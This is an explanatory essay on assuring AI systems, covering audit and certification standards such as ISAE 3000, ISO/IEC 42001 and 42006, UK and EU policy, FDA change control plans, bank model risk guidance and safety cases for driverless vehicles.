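# Assurance for AI Systems: Standards, Governance, Monitoring, Certification and Insurance

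## What assuring an AI system means and the parts it is built from

Assurance is the work of giving people outside a project justified confidence that an AI system and the organisation behind it meet stated requirements. The term comes from accountancy, where an outside accountant examines a company's figures so that investors and lenders need not take the directors' word for them. Cyber security and quality management adopted it before it was applied to AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into three steps: measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the result to those who must decide whether to rely on the system. Some 524 companies were in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, with a combined value of about £1 billion, according to the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*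 (2025), though independent assessors made up a fairly small share.

Accountants work from a stricter definition, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for engagements other than the audit or review of past accounts. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) says an assurance engagement has a practitioner, who gathers evidence; a responsible party, who answers for what is being examined; and intended users, who include people other than the responsible party and whose confidence the conclusion should raise. The practitioner also needs criteria, meaning benchmarks to measure against. The UK government likewise says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Consulting falls outside the IAASB's definition. An expert may help a company make its chatbot safer without giving anyone outside the company more reason to trust it.

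### From a test result to a certificate

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent from a software vendor to serve customers on its website. The agent answers questions about accounts, refunds fees of up to £50 and blocks lost cards. This example helps distinguish several terms that people in AI policy often confuse. The definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

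Testing determines a characteristic of something by a set procedure. Engineers put 5,000 questions about fees to the agent and count the wrong answers. The output is a number, and the number alone does not settle whether the agent is good enough. An audit starts from requirements that somebody fixed in advance. The auditor collects evidence, test results included, and judges how far the agent or the bank meets them. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, insist on a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, because readers of the report have to act on it. A risk assessment, by contrast, ends in an open list of things that might go wrong. (All six writers had posts at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, including audits of hiring software under a New York City law.)

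Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. When a vendor makes this statement about its own AI agent, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. After issuing a certificate, the certifier repeats some of the checks at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the agent stops meeting the requirements. The certificate itself carries no contractual or legal guarantee, so a customer whom the agent misleads gains no claim from the certificate alone.

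An accreditation body examines certifiers, auditors and testing laboratories and formally recognises that they are competent, impartial and consistent. This is meant to prevent outsiders' distrust from shifting from a company to its auditor, a problem that Lam and colleagues, borrowing from the accounting scholar Michael Power, call a "regress of mistrust". Little accreditation of this kind exists for AI. The UK government found in September 2025 that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. UKAS has since been developing accreditation connected with ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard that covers how an organisation runs its AI processes rather than how well any one system performs.

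ISO/IEC use "conformity assessment" as the umbrella term for everything above, including accreditation. The UK government uses it more narrowly, for the procedure that demonstrates, before a product goes on the market, whether it meets the requirements for it. From here on, the term has the narrower sense.

### Who assesses, and who pays

In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own system, either directly or through a consultant whose work it controls. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the system, as the bank might when it checks the agent before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both maker and customer. These labels depend on what is being examined, so the bank's risk team is a second party when it examines the vendor's agent and a first party when it examines the bank's own service to the public. The labels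 don't rank assessors by trustworthiness. ISO/IEC class regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as second parties because they represent users, and a regulator with legal powers may well reach a more accurate assessment than an independent firm without them.

These definitions do not mention payment. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so an auditor can be independent even if the company it audits pays it. But the fee could compromise the auditor's impartiality, which ISO/IEC defines separately as objectivity about the outcome. Lam and colleagues accept that companies may pay their own auditors, as they do in financial auditing, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

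Assessors also differ in how much of the testing they do themselves. In what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, the auditor measures the agent's error rate. In an attestation engagement, the vendor or the bank measures it and the auditor checks the measurement. Lam and colleagues base their own procedure on checking, reasoning that auditors who have run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge whether the tests were any good. They concede that hands-on testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. This is a serious concern because a vendor that chooses the test questions can choose easy ones, and an auditor who checks only the vendor's arithmetic would miss that.

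### Limited and reasonable assurance

No assessor can offer certainty. The IAASB recognises two levels of confidence, reasonable assurance and limited assurance, which differ in how much engagement risk they allow. Engagement risk is the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that contains a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may stay higher, and the practitioner runs fewer tests, chooses different ones or draws smaller samples.

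The wording of the conclusion shows which level of assurance the auditor is giving. Suppose the bank states that its agent gets fewer than one in a hundred fee questions wrong. After a reasonable-assurance engagement, the auditor writes that in its opinion the statement is fair. After a limited engagement, the auditor writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest a material error, a phrase from *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). An auditor who had checked rather little could honestly write that. The IAASB does set a low minimum, expecting the work to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential".

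Limited assurance is adequate for a listed company's half-year accounts because, as ICAEW explains, the same auditor has recently tested the company's controls and the figures come from double-entry books. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee calculated on a spreadsheet, where the auditor may have no past trend to compare with and little to cross-check. Most figures about AI systems are more like the carbon footprint. The bank's error rate depends on who chose the questions and who marked the answers, and there are no double-entry records to help catch a mistake. A limited-assurance report on such a figure may be worth very little, which is a good reason to follow Lam and colleagues in stating the level of assurance in every published audit report.

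### How the parts fit together

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), a survey first circulated in 2021, describes how these parts fit together. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) lists the same parts: general and sector standards, governance, monitoring, the search for unknown risks, certification and insurance.

On this map, work starts with assessments and governance. Technical assessors examine the system for robustness, bias, explainability and privacy. Before release, other assessors consider whom the system could harm and how to reduce that harm. Governance covers what tests cannot measure, such as who makes decisions, what training the staff have, where a human stays in the loop and who is liable when something goes wrong. Red teams act as hostile users to find risks that nobody thought to list. After release, staff keep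 monitoring the system, using a traffic-light display. This work produces an audit trail, a set of documents that an outsider can follow.

The auditor then compares the trail with standards. General standards come from bodies not tied to one industry, such as ISO and IEC or the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Sector standards come from bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British finance. Koshiyama and colleagues expect both kinds, though they object to treating a system as high-risk merely because of its sector. They also distinguish seven levels of access, which determine how deeply the auditor can examine the system.

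A trail that matches the standards can support a certificate. The same evidence can support insurance, since an insurer needs to understand each kind of risk to price it. The certificate might cover a whole system, an engineer, a "responsible AI officer" or a single property such as privacy. But Koshiyama and colleagues report that such properties trade off against each other. A more explainable model may perform worse or protect privacy less, and stronger privacy can make harm to particular groups harder to assess. A vendor could therefore earn a privacy certificate through a change that makes bias harder to find. Koshiyama and colleagues leave open whether one certificate should cover everything, who the certifying bodies would be, and how those bodies would differ from auditors.

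A shorter overview for the OECD's AI website, also called *Towards algorithm auditing*, stresses a further limit, which is that assurance extends only to the law or standard covered by the audit. The bank's agent could pass an audit for bias and still break data-protection law.

Several of the survey's authors worked for Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI audits, so its closing forecast of exponential growth in auditing over the coming decade should be discounted. The survey's map of the assurance stages does not depend on that forecast, but the survey offers no evidence that systems which go through every stage do less harm than systems which skip them. Insurance is the weakest part of the map, supported in 2024 by little more than a paragraph of expectations. techUK has since reported some progress. Its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) said that insurers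 were factoring assurance practices into decisions about cover and that investors were asking for assurance evidence before committing money, though techUK is the technology industry's trade association.

At the invented bank, different people handle different parts of assurance. Testers measure how often the agent misstates a fee and check whether a stranger can persuade it to reveal someone's balance. Managers decide who may raise the £50 refund limit and who can switch the agent off at night. They can use a general standard to check whether they run AI as any careful organisation would, and the financial regulator's rules to check whether the agent treats customers as a bank must. Monitoring staff check whether the live agent still behaves properly after the vendor updates the underlying model. An outside auditor establishes whether the bank's account of this work is true, and a certifier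 presents the finding in a form that customers can use without reading the evidence. The insurer works out who pays, and how much, if the agent promises ten thousand people a refund they aren't owed.

### Four tests of accountability

The bank could do all of these things and still not be accountable to anyone. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models, applies this definition to AI and explicitly includes the standards for judgement. Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) applies a similar definition to AI itself and concludes that too often nobody can question it, let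 alone sanction it. For assurance, it is simpler to hold the organisation accountable than the model, because only the organisation can pay a fine.

Bovens argues that publishing information is not enough for accountability, because publication does not by itself lead any particular body to scrutinise it. Accountability also differs from volunteering information because it carries the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone ever imposes one. The body that exposes a fault need not be the one that punishes it. Public audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings and, as Bovens notes, leave this to parliament. A private AI auditor is in much the same position, but there may be no equivalent of parliament to enforce its findings.

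Four tests follow for any assurance scheme:

1. Who answers? A named organisation or person has to explain the system's conduct.
2. To whom? Some identifiable body must be able to ask questions and pass judgement.
3. On what evidence? The body needs evidence good enough to contradict the company, and stated requirements to judge it by.
4. With what consequence? A bad answer has to be able to cost something, whether a fine, a certificate, a contract or a higher premium.

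All four tests apply to every proposal below. A scheme that fails one may still be useful, but it does not provide accountability. For example, a certificate on the bank's website is only publicity if nobody can question the bank about it or revoke it.

Hardly anyone wants to rely on a single part, but people disagree about which to rely on most. Some want a general standard for all sectors, while others would leave assurance to each sector's own regulator. Others favour governance inside the organisation, monitoring after release, independent auditors with inside access, or verification bodies approved by the state. Some favour insurers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, while sceptics would not rely on private assurance at all. Much of the disagreement is about whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them, and whether insurers can price AI risk and make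 companies safer by covering it.

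## The case for one general standard for all sectors

Suppose the vendor that sold the bank its customer-service agent also sells much the same agent to a hospital, an airline and a chain of letting agents. If each customer writes its own questionnaire about testing, training data and human oversight, the vendor has to supply the same evidence in four forms, and nobody can compare the answers. The letting agents have no regulator of their own to prompt them, so they may not ask at all. Supporters of a general standard want the vendor to meet one set of requirements, have one competent outsider check that it does, and show every customer the result.

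Supporters of a single general standard usually have in mind ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. ISO does not issue certificates itself. Private certification bodies do the auditing, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

Auditors who certify against the standard must all know the AI vocabulary in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and follow the same rules for gathering evidence and reaching a decision. ISO (2025) argues that this makes certificates consistent enough for customers and regulators to trust. The UK government adds that accreditation based on international standards could help British assurance firms sell abroad. The Certification Working Group, a panel of academics, auditors and technology companies, makes the case for sectors without a regulator. Its *Artificial Intelligence Certification*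 (2024) held that neither markets nor regulators were ready to verify every element of trustworthy AI, so certification would have to verify some of them.

The argument about cost is less clear. A certifier may combine the AI audit with an audit of information security or quality management, which should save money for a vendor that already holds those certificates. But a small vendor with a single customer would pay for a certificate when a questionnaire might have been enough. The UK government cites a 2021 survey which found that approval under the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the price.

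### From scope to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 arranges an organisation's AI policies, responsibilities and routines in the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting that ISO 9001 uses for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 uses for information security.

The vendor first decides which activities, sites and AI systems the certificate will cover (its scope). It then makes two assessments, which *AI Governance and Assurance* (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026) presents as distinctive features of the standard. (Both authors work for BSI, the British Standards Institution, which helps to write standards and also sells certification.) In the risk assessment, the vendor considers what could go wrong and how likely it is, for example that an update makes the agent refund some fees twice. In the impact assessment, it considers how the system could affect people and society,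 for example that a customer misses a payment because the agent gave the wrong date.

Next the vendor chooses controls to deal with what it found. An annex to the standard lists 38, including controls on where training data came from, how staff validate a model before release and what the company expects of its suppliers. The vendor records its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for each control it adopts or leaves out. It then has to run the system in practice, audit itself and report the results to its managers.

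The certifier's work starts only at this point, and two standards govern it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board, sets out both clause by clause in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers that want its approval. The certifier first checks that the scope covers all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Without that rule, a vendor could get certified for only the best-run part of its business.

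Before stage 1, the certifier must ask whether the vendor will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit properly without that material, it must not start until the vendor grants access. In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's documents to learn how the system is supposed to work and whether the vendor is ready for the main audit.

Stage 2 is the main audit. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records for evidence that the controls operate and that the vendor follows its own policies. They record each failure against a specific requirement, but they aren't allowed to recommend a remedy, because they would then be auditing their own advice the next year. If a failure is major, the certifier must verify the repair before it issues a certificate. If it can't verify the repair within six months, it must repeat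 stage 2. If a failure is minor, the vendor only needs an acceptable plan to fix it.

People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and carries out a full renewal audit before the certificate expires. It can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. If the vendor persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to let the auditors in, the certifier has to suspend the certificate. If the vendor still doesn't fix the problems, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

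For example, Auditdata (2026), a Copenhagen company, received a certificate in April 2026 that covers its use of AI in developing, operating and improving its products, in its consulting services and in its internal processes. The certificate cites version 02 of the statement of applicability and sets 9 April 2027 as the deadline for the first surveillance audit. It also includes a statement, required by ISO/IEC 42006, that the certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services."

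The arrangement between the vendor and the certifier does reasonably well on the four tests of accountability. The vendor has to explain itself, the auditors can use its own records to contradict it, and it can lose the certificate over a bad answer. The bank is in a weaker position because the audit report goes to the vendor and the certifier has to keep most of what it learned confidential. The bank may see little more than a page like Auditdata's.

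### Who checks the certifiers

Certifiers had been working with ISO/IEC 42001 for some time before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. The newer standard deals mainly with whether auditors know enough about AI and are independent enough to report unwelcome findings.

Each auditor needs at least four years' practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, as well as 24 hours of training and recent audit experience. One year is not much for someone who has to judge how a company validates its models. But the team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Because few people had done AI audits at first, lead auditors may count information-security audits in their place for up to two years after the year of publication.

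To protect independence, ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from advising its AI clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits under another name. The certifier can't outsource the audit. It also can't compete on price by sending auditors for fewer days than the standard prescribes, a number that depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI. It must carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to the client's turnover. The standard still allows the client to choose the certifier and pay its fee.

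An accreditation body then checks the certifier against both sets of rules. On NABCB's form, the certifier must show clause by clause where its procedures meet the requirements, and the assessors mark every answer. In Britain, UKAS ran a pilot with seven certifiers in a first group and twelve more in a second. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to receive UKAS accreditation, having already received the Dutch equivalent. UKAS has since finished the pilot and still accepts applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Accreditation is voluntary, though, so a company can still buy a certificate from a firm that nobody has examined. BSI's press release, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, raised the prospect of a "wild west" of such firms. The danger is real enough, although BSI gains if buyers fear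 them.

### The UK roadmap

Besides certifiers of management systems, the assurance trade includes firms that test models for bias, assess risks or review documents. Customers have little way of knowing which of these firms are any good. The UK government addressed this problem in its September 2025 roadmap, which cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

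The government considered three models: certification or registration of individual assessors, certification of procedures such as a method for auditing bias, and accreditation of assessment firms. It preferred to start with individuals. It thought too few standards existed for accreditation to achieve much, and that certifying a procedure might suggest experts agreed on the right method when they didn't. But it also thought it was too early to make assessment a regulated profession. It promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and work out what information companies should give them. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

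Accountants are less sure that AI assurance needs many new standards. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of technology policy, said that assessors could already apply ISAE 3000 to AI, but that it might not be sufficient. ISAE 3000 is also a general standard, but others have to supply the criteria for a good AI system.

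The roadmap's market forecast needs caution because it is bold and comes from a department whose job includes promoting the industry. The government estimated that the sector employed about 12,500 people and expected its value to rise about eighteenfold from 2024, to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption fall.

Some accredited certification for individual assessors has since become available. In August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB's schemes for certifying people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). This is a small-scale version of the professional model, but it covers only one standard and does not help a buyer judge whether a model tester is competent.

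### What a certificate leaves out

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a buyer can learn very little from the certificate about how the product behaves. Auditors have to interview, observe and read, but no rule requires them to ask the vendor's agent a single question. They check the vendor against objectives that it largely set for itself. A vendor whose policy tolerates three wrong answers in a hundred about fees conforms if it measures the errors and acts when they exceed that rate. It gets the same certificate as a rival that tolerates one in a thousand.

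Although it favoured certification, the Certification Working Group argued in 2024 that early management standards for AI either left "responsible" undefined or defined it in detail that might not match what governments or societies want. The standards covered how a company makes decisions, but not whether it should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. The group did not think standards committees should decide this either, and wanted governments to set the objectives first.

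Supporters rightly point out that a test result describes one version of a system, and the vendor may replace the underlying model a month later. A buyer then needs to know whether anyone at the vendor will notice if the new version misstates fees, and a management system is supposed to ensure that someone does. This is a strong argument for having the certificate as well as a test, but it gives buyers little reason to accept the certificate instead of one.

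They also reply that the certificate can form part of a larger scheme. In the introduction to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025) explains that a product certification scheme can use the management certificate to avoid repeating checks. BSI already sells product tests separately. A client uploads its model and data, and BSI measures properties such as accuracy, bias and robustness with metrics that come partly from ISO/IEC standards. But the supported tasks that Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati list include image recognition, classification and biometrics, and not conversational agents like the one the bank bought. A client may also send a file of predictions instead of the model, but BSI then has to trust that the model produced them.

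Buyers may think the certificate applies to the product, and sellers have little reason to correct them. Certified companies are not allowed to use the certificate to imply that a product has been certified. Yet BSI's own slides quote a manager at a medical software company who says that certification means "physicians can trust the system" to give reliable and accurate guidance, which the audit does not establish.

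Most of the evidence BSI offers for the certificate's effect is client testimony in the same slides. The head of Umony, for instance, values being able to tell banks that its system is safe to use on their data. So certificates probably help companies to sell. To find out whether certified companies also cause less harm, somebody would have to compare their incidents with those of similar companies that have no certificate.

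There are few certificates to compare yet. CEPA reports that Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft hold them for parts of their operations, but NovelVista, a training company, puts the worldwide total at only about 350 organisations in mid-2026. That figure is uncertain because it comes from industry compilations, and ISO keeps no official count. Even if the true total is several times higher, the standard is used far less than older ISO standards. The *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counted 96,709 certificates for information security and 1,474,118 for quality management.

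### General rules for products in EU law

The EU's AI Act answers more of the objection because it sets general requirements for the system as well as its maker. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Others are parts of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The vendor's fee-refunding agent would probably fall outside both annexes, but a tool that scored the bank's loan applicants would fall under Annex III.

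The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment, which covers requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and more. For most Annex III uses, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider do this alone. Its staff check their own quality management, compare the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring after release match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The loan-scoring tool could therefore reach the bank without any third party checking it.

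Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from camera footage, face a stricter rule. A notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself. For police and immigration uses, a public authority takes the notified body's place. Makers of medical devices and other Annex I products follow the procedure in the law for that product, which often already involves a notified body. BSI's slides wrongly state that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment, an error that favours BSI because it sells assessments.

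A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and whose reference it publishes in the EU's Official Journal. Following one gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. ISO/IEC 42001 carries no such presumption. Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the publication of the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management.

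Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 ties a company's routines to the Act's product requirements, but it is still a process standard. Companion standards on data quality and bias were drafts in March 2026. Following EN 18286 alone therefore doesn't exempt a maker of biometric software from assessment by a notified body, at least on a plain reading of Article 43.

Slow progress on the standards has already delayed the law. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cobalt says this was because the standards, the assessment system and the Commission's guidance were all unfinished. The delay counts against the general approach, or at least against its speed. Requirements that must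 suit both recruiters and border guards are broad, and companies can't easily show that they meet them until a committee has worked out the detail.

The committees' work has also raised the Certification Working Group's question of who decides. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission in November 2026 to make the development of these standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A committee that decides how much bias testing is enough is making policy, and the people affected have little chance to object if they can't see its work.

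The legislators took one industry, machinery, out of the Act's full high-risk rules because applying them alongside the existing machinery regulation might have created overlaps. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, the Commission must now write the same high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machine makers will therefore face much the same demands, but under their own sector's law.

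## The case for assurance by each sector's own regulator

Supporters of sector regulation would treat most industries as the EU now treats machinery, leaving assurance to the authority that already supervises the product. They first argue that an AI system's safety can be measured only for a specific use. Suppose the vendor's agent gives a wrong answer three times in a hundred. At the bank, most of those mistakes cost a customer a few pounds, and staff can correct them. At the hospital, where the agent advises patients whether to come in, the error rate means little until somebody works out how many mistakes caused needless trips and how many were heart attacks mistaken for indigestion.

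The same is true within a single bank. In *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI* (2022), Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock compare a model that decides who gets a loan with one that flags possible money laundering. The loan model has to rank borrowers correctly, predict the right number of defaults and give reasons that a rejected applicant can follow. Exact probabilities matter far less for the money-laundering model, where the bank mostly cares about the share of false alarms. The three, who worked for Bain, EY and NVIDIA, conclude that the tests should depend on how a model is used, whether it is a simple scorecard or a neural network.

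Regulators of medicine, banking and transport already employ people who know how things go wrong in their industries, and they can demand records that a private auditor has to ask for. They can also stop a product from being used, whereas a company that certifies vendors against ISO/IEC 42001 can only withdraw its certificate.

### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the review compares the device with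 its predicate, it can be undemanding if the predicate sets a low standard. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which needs no predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, based on evidence about the device itself.

Makers of AI software want to keep retraining it, but a change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new submission to the FDA. The FDA therefore lets the maker describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it approves together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, gives the details.

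Take an invented company whose software flags suspected bleeding on brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The company intends to add a third make of scanner and to retrain the software on new scans so that it misses fewer bleeds.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The new version might have to catch at least 95 of every 100 bleeds on the new scanner, using scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.
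3. The impact assessment weighs benefits against risks. Retraining for the third scanner could make the software worse on the first two, so the company promises to retest on all three.

Once the FDA has cleared the device with its plan, the company can retrain the software, run the tests and release a version that passes, without asking the FDA again. If the new version catches only 93 bleeds in 100, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to make a new submission, because that is a new use.

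The plan covers later versions as well as the current one, unlike an ordinary product test. It also goes further than a management certificate, because the regulator has reviewed both the pass mark and the company's process for setting it.

The plan is legally binding once the FDA authorises it, although the guidance on writing one is not. If a maker departs from the plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. The rules also limit gradual drift. A rival that claims its product is equivalent must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission. But the company tests each update itself, and the FDA does not check the results before the new version reaches patients.

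Generative AI is harder to assess this way because a system that writes free text has no short list of outputs to score. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices in August. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, one idea in it is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The paper has no regulatory force. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that it drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, and MedTech Dive found no device on the market that used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has a working method for software that reads scans, but it is still asking how to regulate software that talks to patients.

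### Banks and model risk

American bank supervisors worry about "model risk", the losses a bank may suffer by relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. They published joint guidance on it in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The revision kept the basic method, which can be illustrated with a model that scores loan applicants.

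The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. A good inventory also shows whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions, in which case they could all fail together.

Validation comes next, normally before anyone uses the model. The validators examine its design, assumptions and data, and then compare its predictions with events. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank has to consider adjusting or rebuilding it. The agencies want "effective challenge", which requires experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed, so that the head of lending can't ignore them.

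Review continues for as long as the bank uses the model, because customers and markets change. A bank that buys a model is supposed to do the same, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. The validators may be the bank's own employees, so this is first-party assessment. Government examiners who inspect the bank provide the outside check.

Banks have also had to decide how much a model may change before somebody must approve it again. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues describe supervisors sorting changes by materiality, so that small ones need less work. The researchers thought supervisors would reject a model that materially changed itself if it was used to set a bank's capital, but they welcomed self-learning models for detecting fraud, because fraudsters also adapt. In either case, the bank has to archive old versions so that it can reconstruct past decisions, such as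 why an earlier model refused somebody a loan.

The 2026 revision narrowed and relaxed the regime. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they want effort to vary with a model's importance. They excluded generative and agentic AI, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving", so an American bank would apply the guidance to its loan-scoring model but not to a customer-service agent that can refund fees. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against breaches of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of models.

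One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), filled part of the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses a recent executive order's term for AI, and the framework covers ordinary tools such as customer-service agents. The OCC suggests classing risk by the consequences of failure, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The agency notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The April guidance would not cover that simple agent either, because it excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

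A bank following the framework might record what the refund agent may do, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. The bank would also decide whether a person approves each refund or watches the agent and can stop it. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use tools they already have. The method seems sound, and there are plenty of examiners to apply it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). It is less clear that examiners have enough leverage. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat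 has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Banking does well on three of the four tests of accountability (who answers, to whom and on what evidence), but current policy weakens the fourth, consequences.

### Automated vehicles and the safety case

A driverless car has no earlier approved product to be compared with, and it can meet too many situations for a fixed list of tests to cover. Mileage alone can't establish its safety either. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A software update could then make those miles irrelevant.

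Developers write a safety case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim that the system is safe. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers did. A widely used definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". This matches the sector view that safety depends on what a system is used for and where.

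Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between two airport terminals. Its main claim is that the shuttle is safe enough for passengers on this route at up to 30 km/h. The company supports this with three smaller claims, each of which needs evidence: the shuttle stops before it hits anyone who steps into the road, it comes to a safe halt if a sensor fails, and staff notice when roadworks change the route.

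For the first, the company might argue that at 30 km/h the shuttle travels about 4 metres before the brakes act and 9 metres while braking, or 13 in all. In track tests, its sensors detect a pedestrian at 30 metres, which leaves a good margin. In heavy rain, however, the braking force halves and the sensors reach only 20 metres. The shuttle then needs about 22 metres to stop, so the claim is false. The company can either cut the speed in heavy rain to 20 km/h, so that the shuttle stops in about 11 metres, or suspend the service. Either way, the restriction becomes part of the claim, and an assessor can check whether the shuttle complies with it.

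The weakness of a safety case is that the company chooses which claims to argue for. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. A safety case that dealt only with avoiding collisions would not have covered what the car should do with a person underneath it. An assessor who knows the industry is more likely to notice the missing claim than one who only checks the evidence for the claims the company included.

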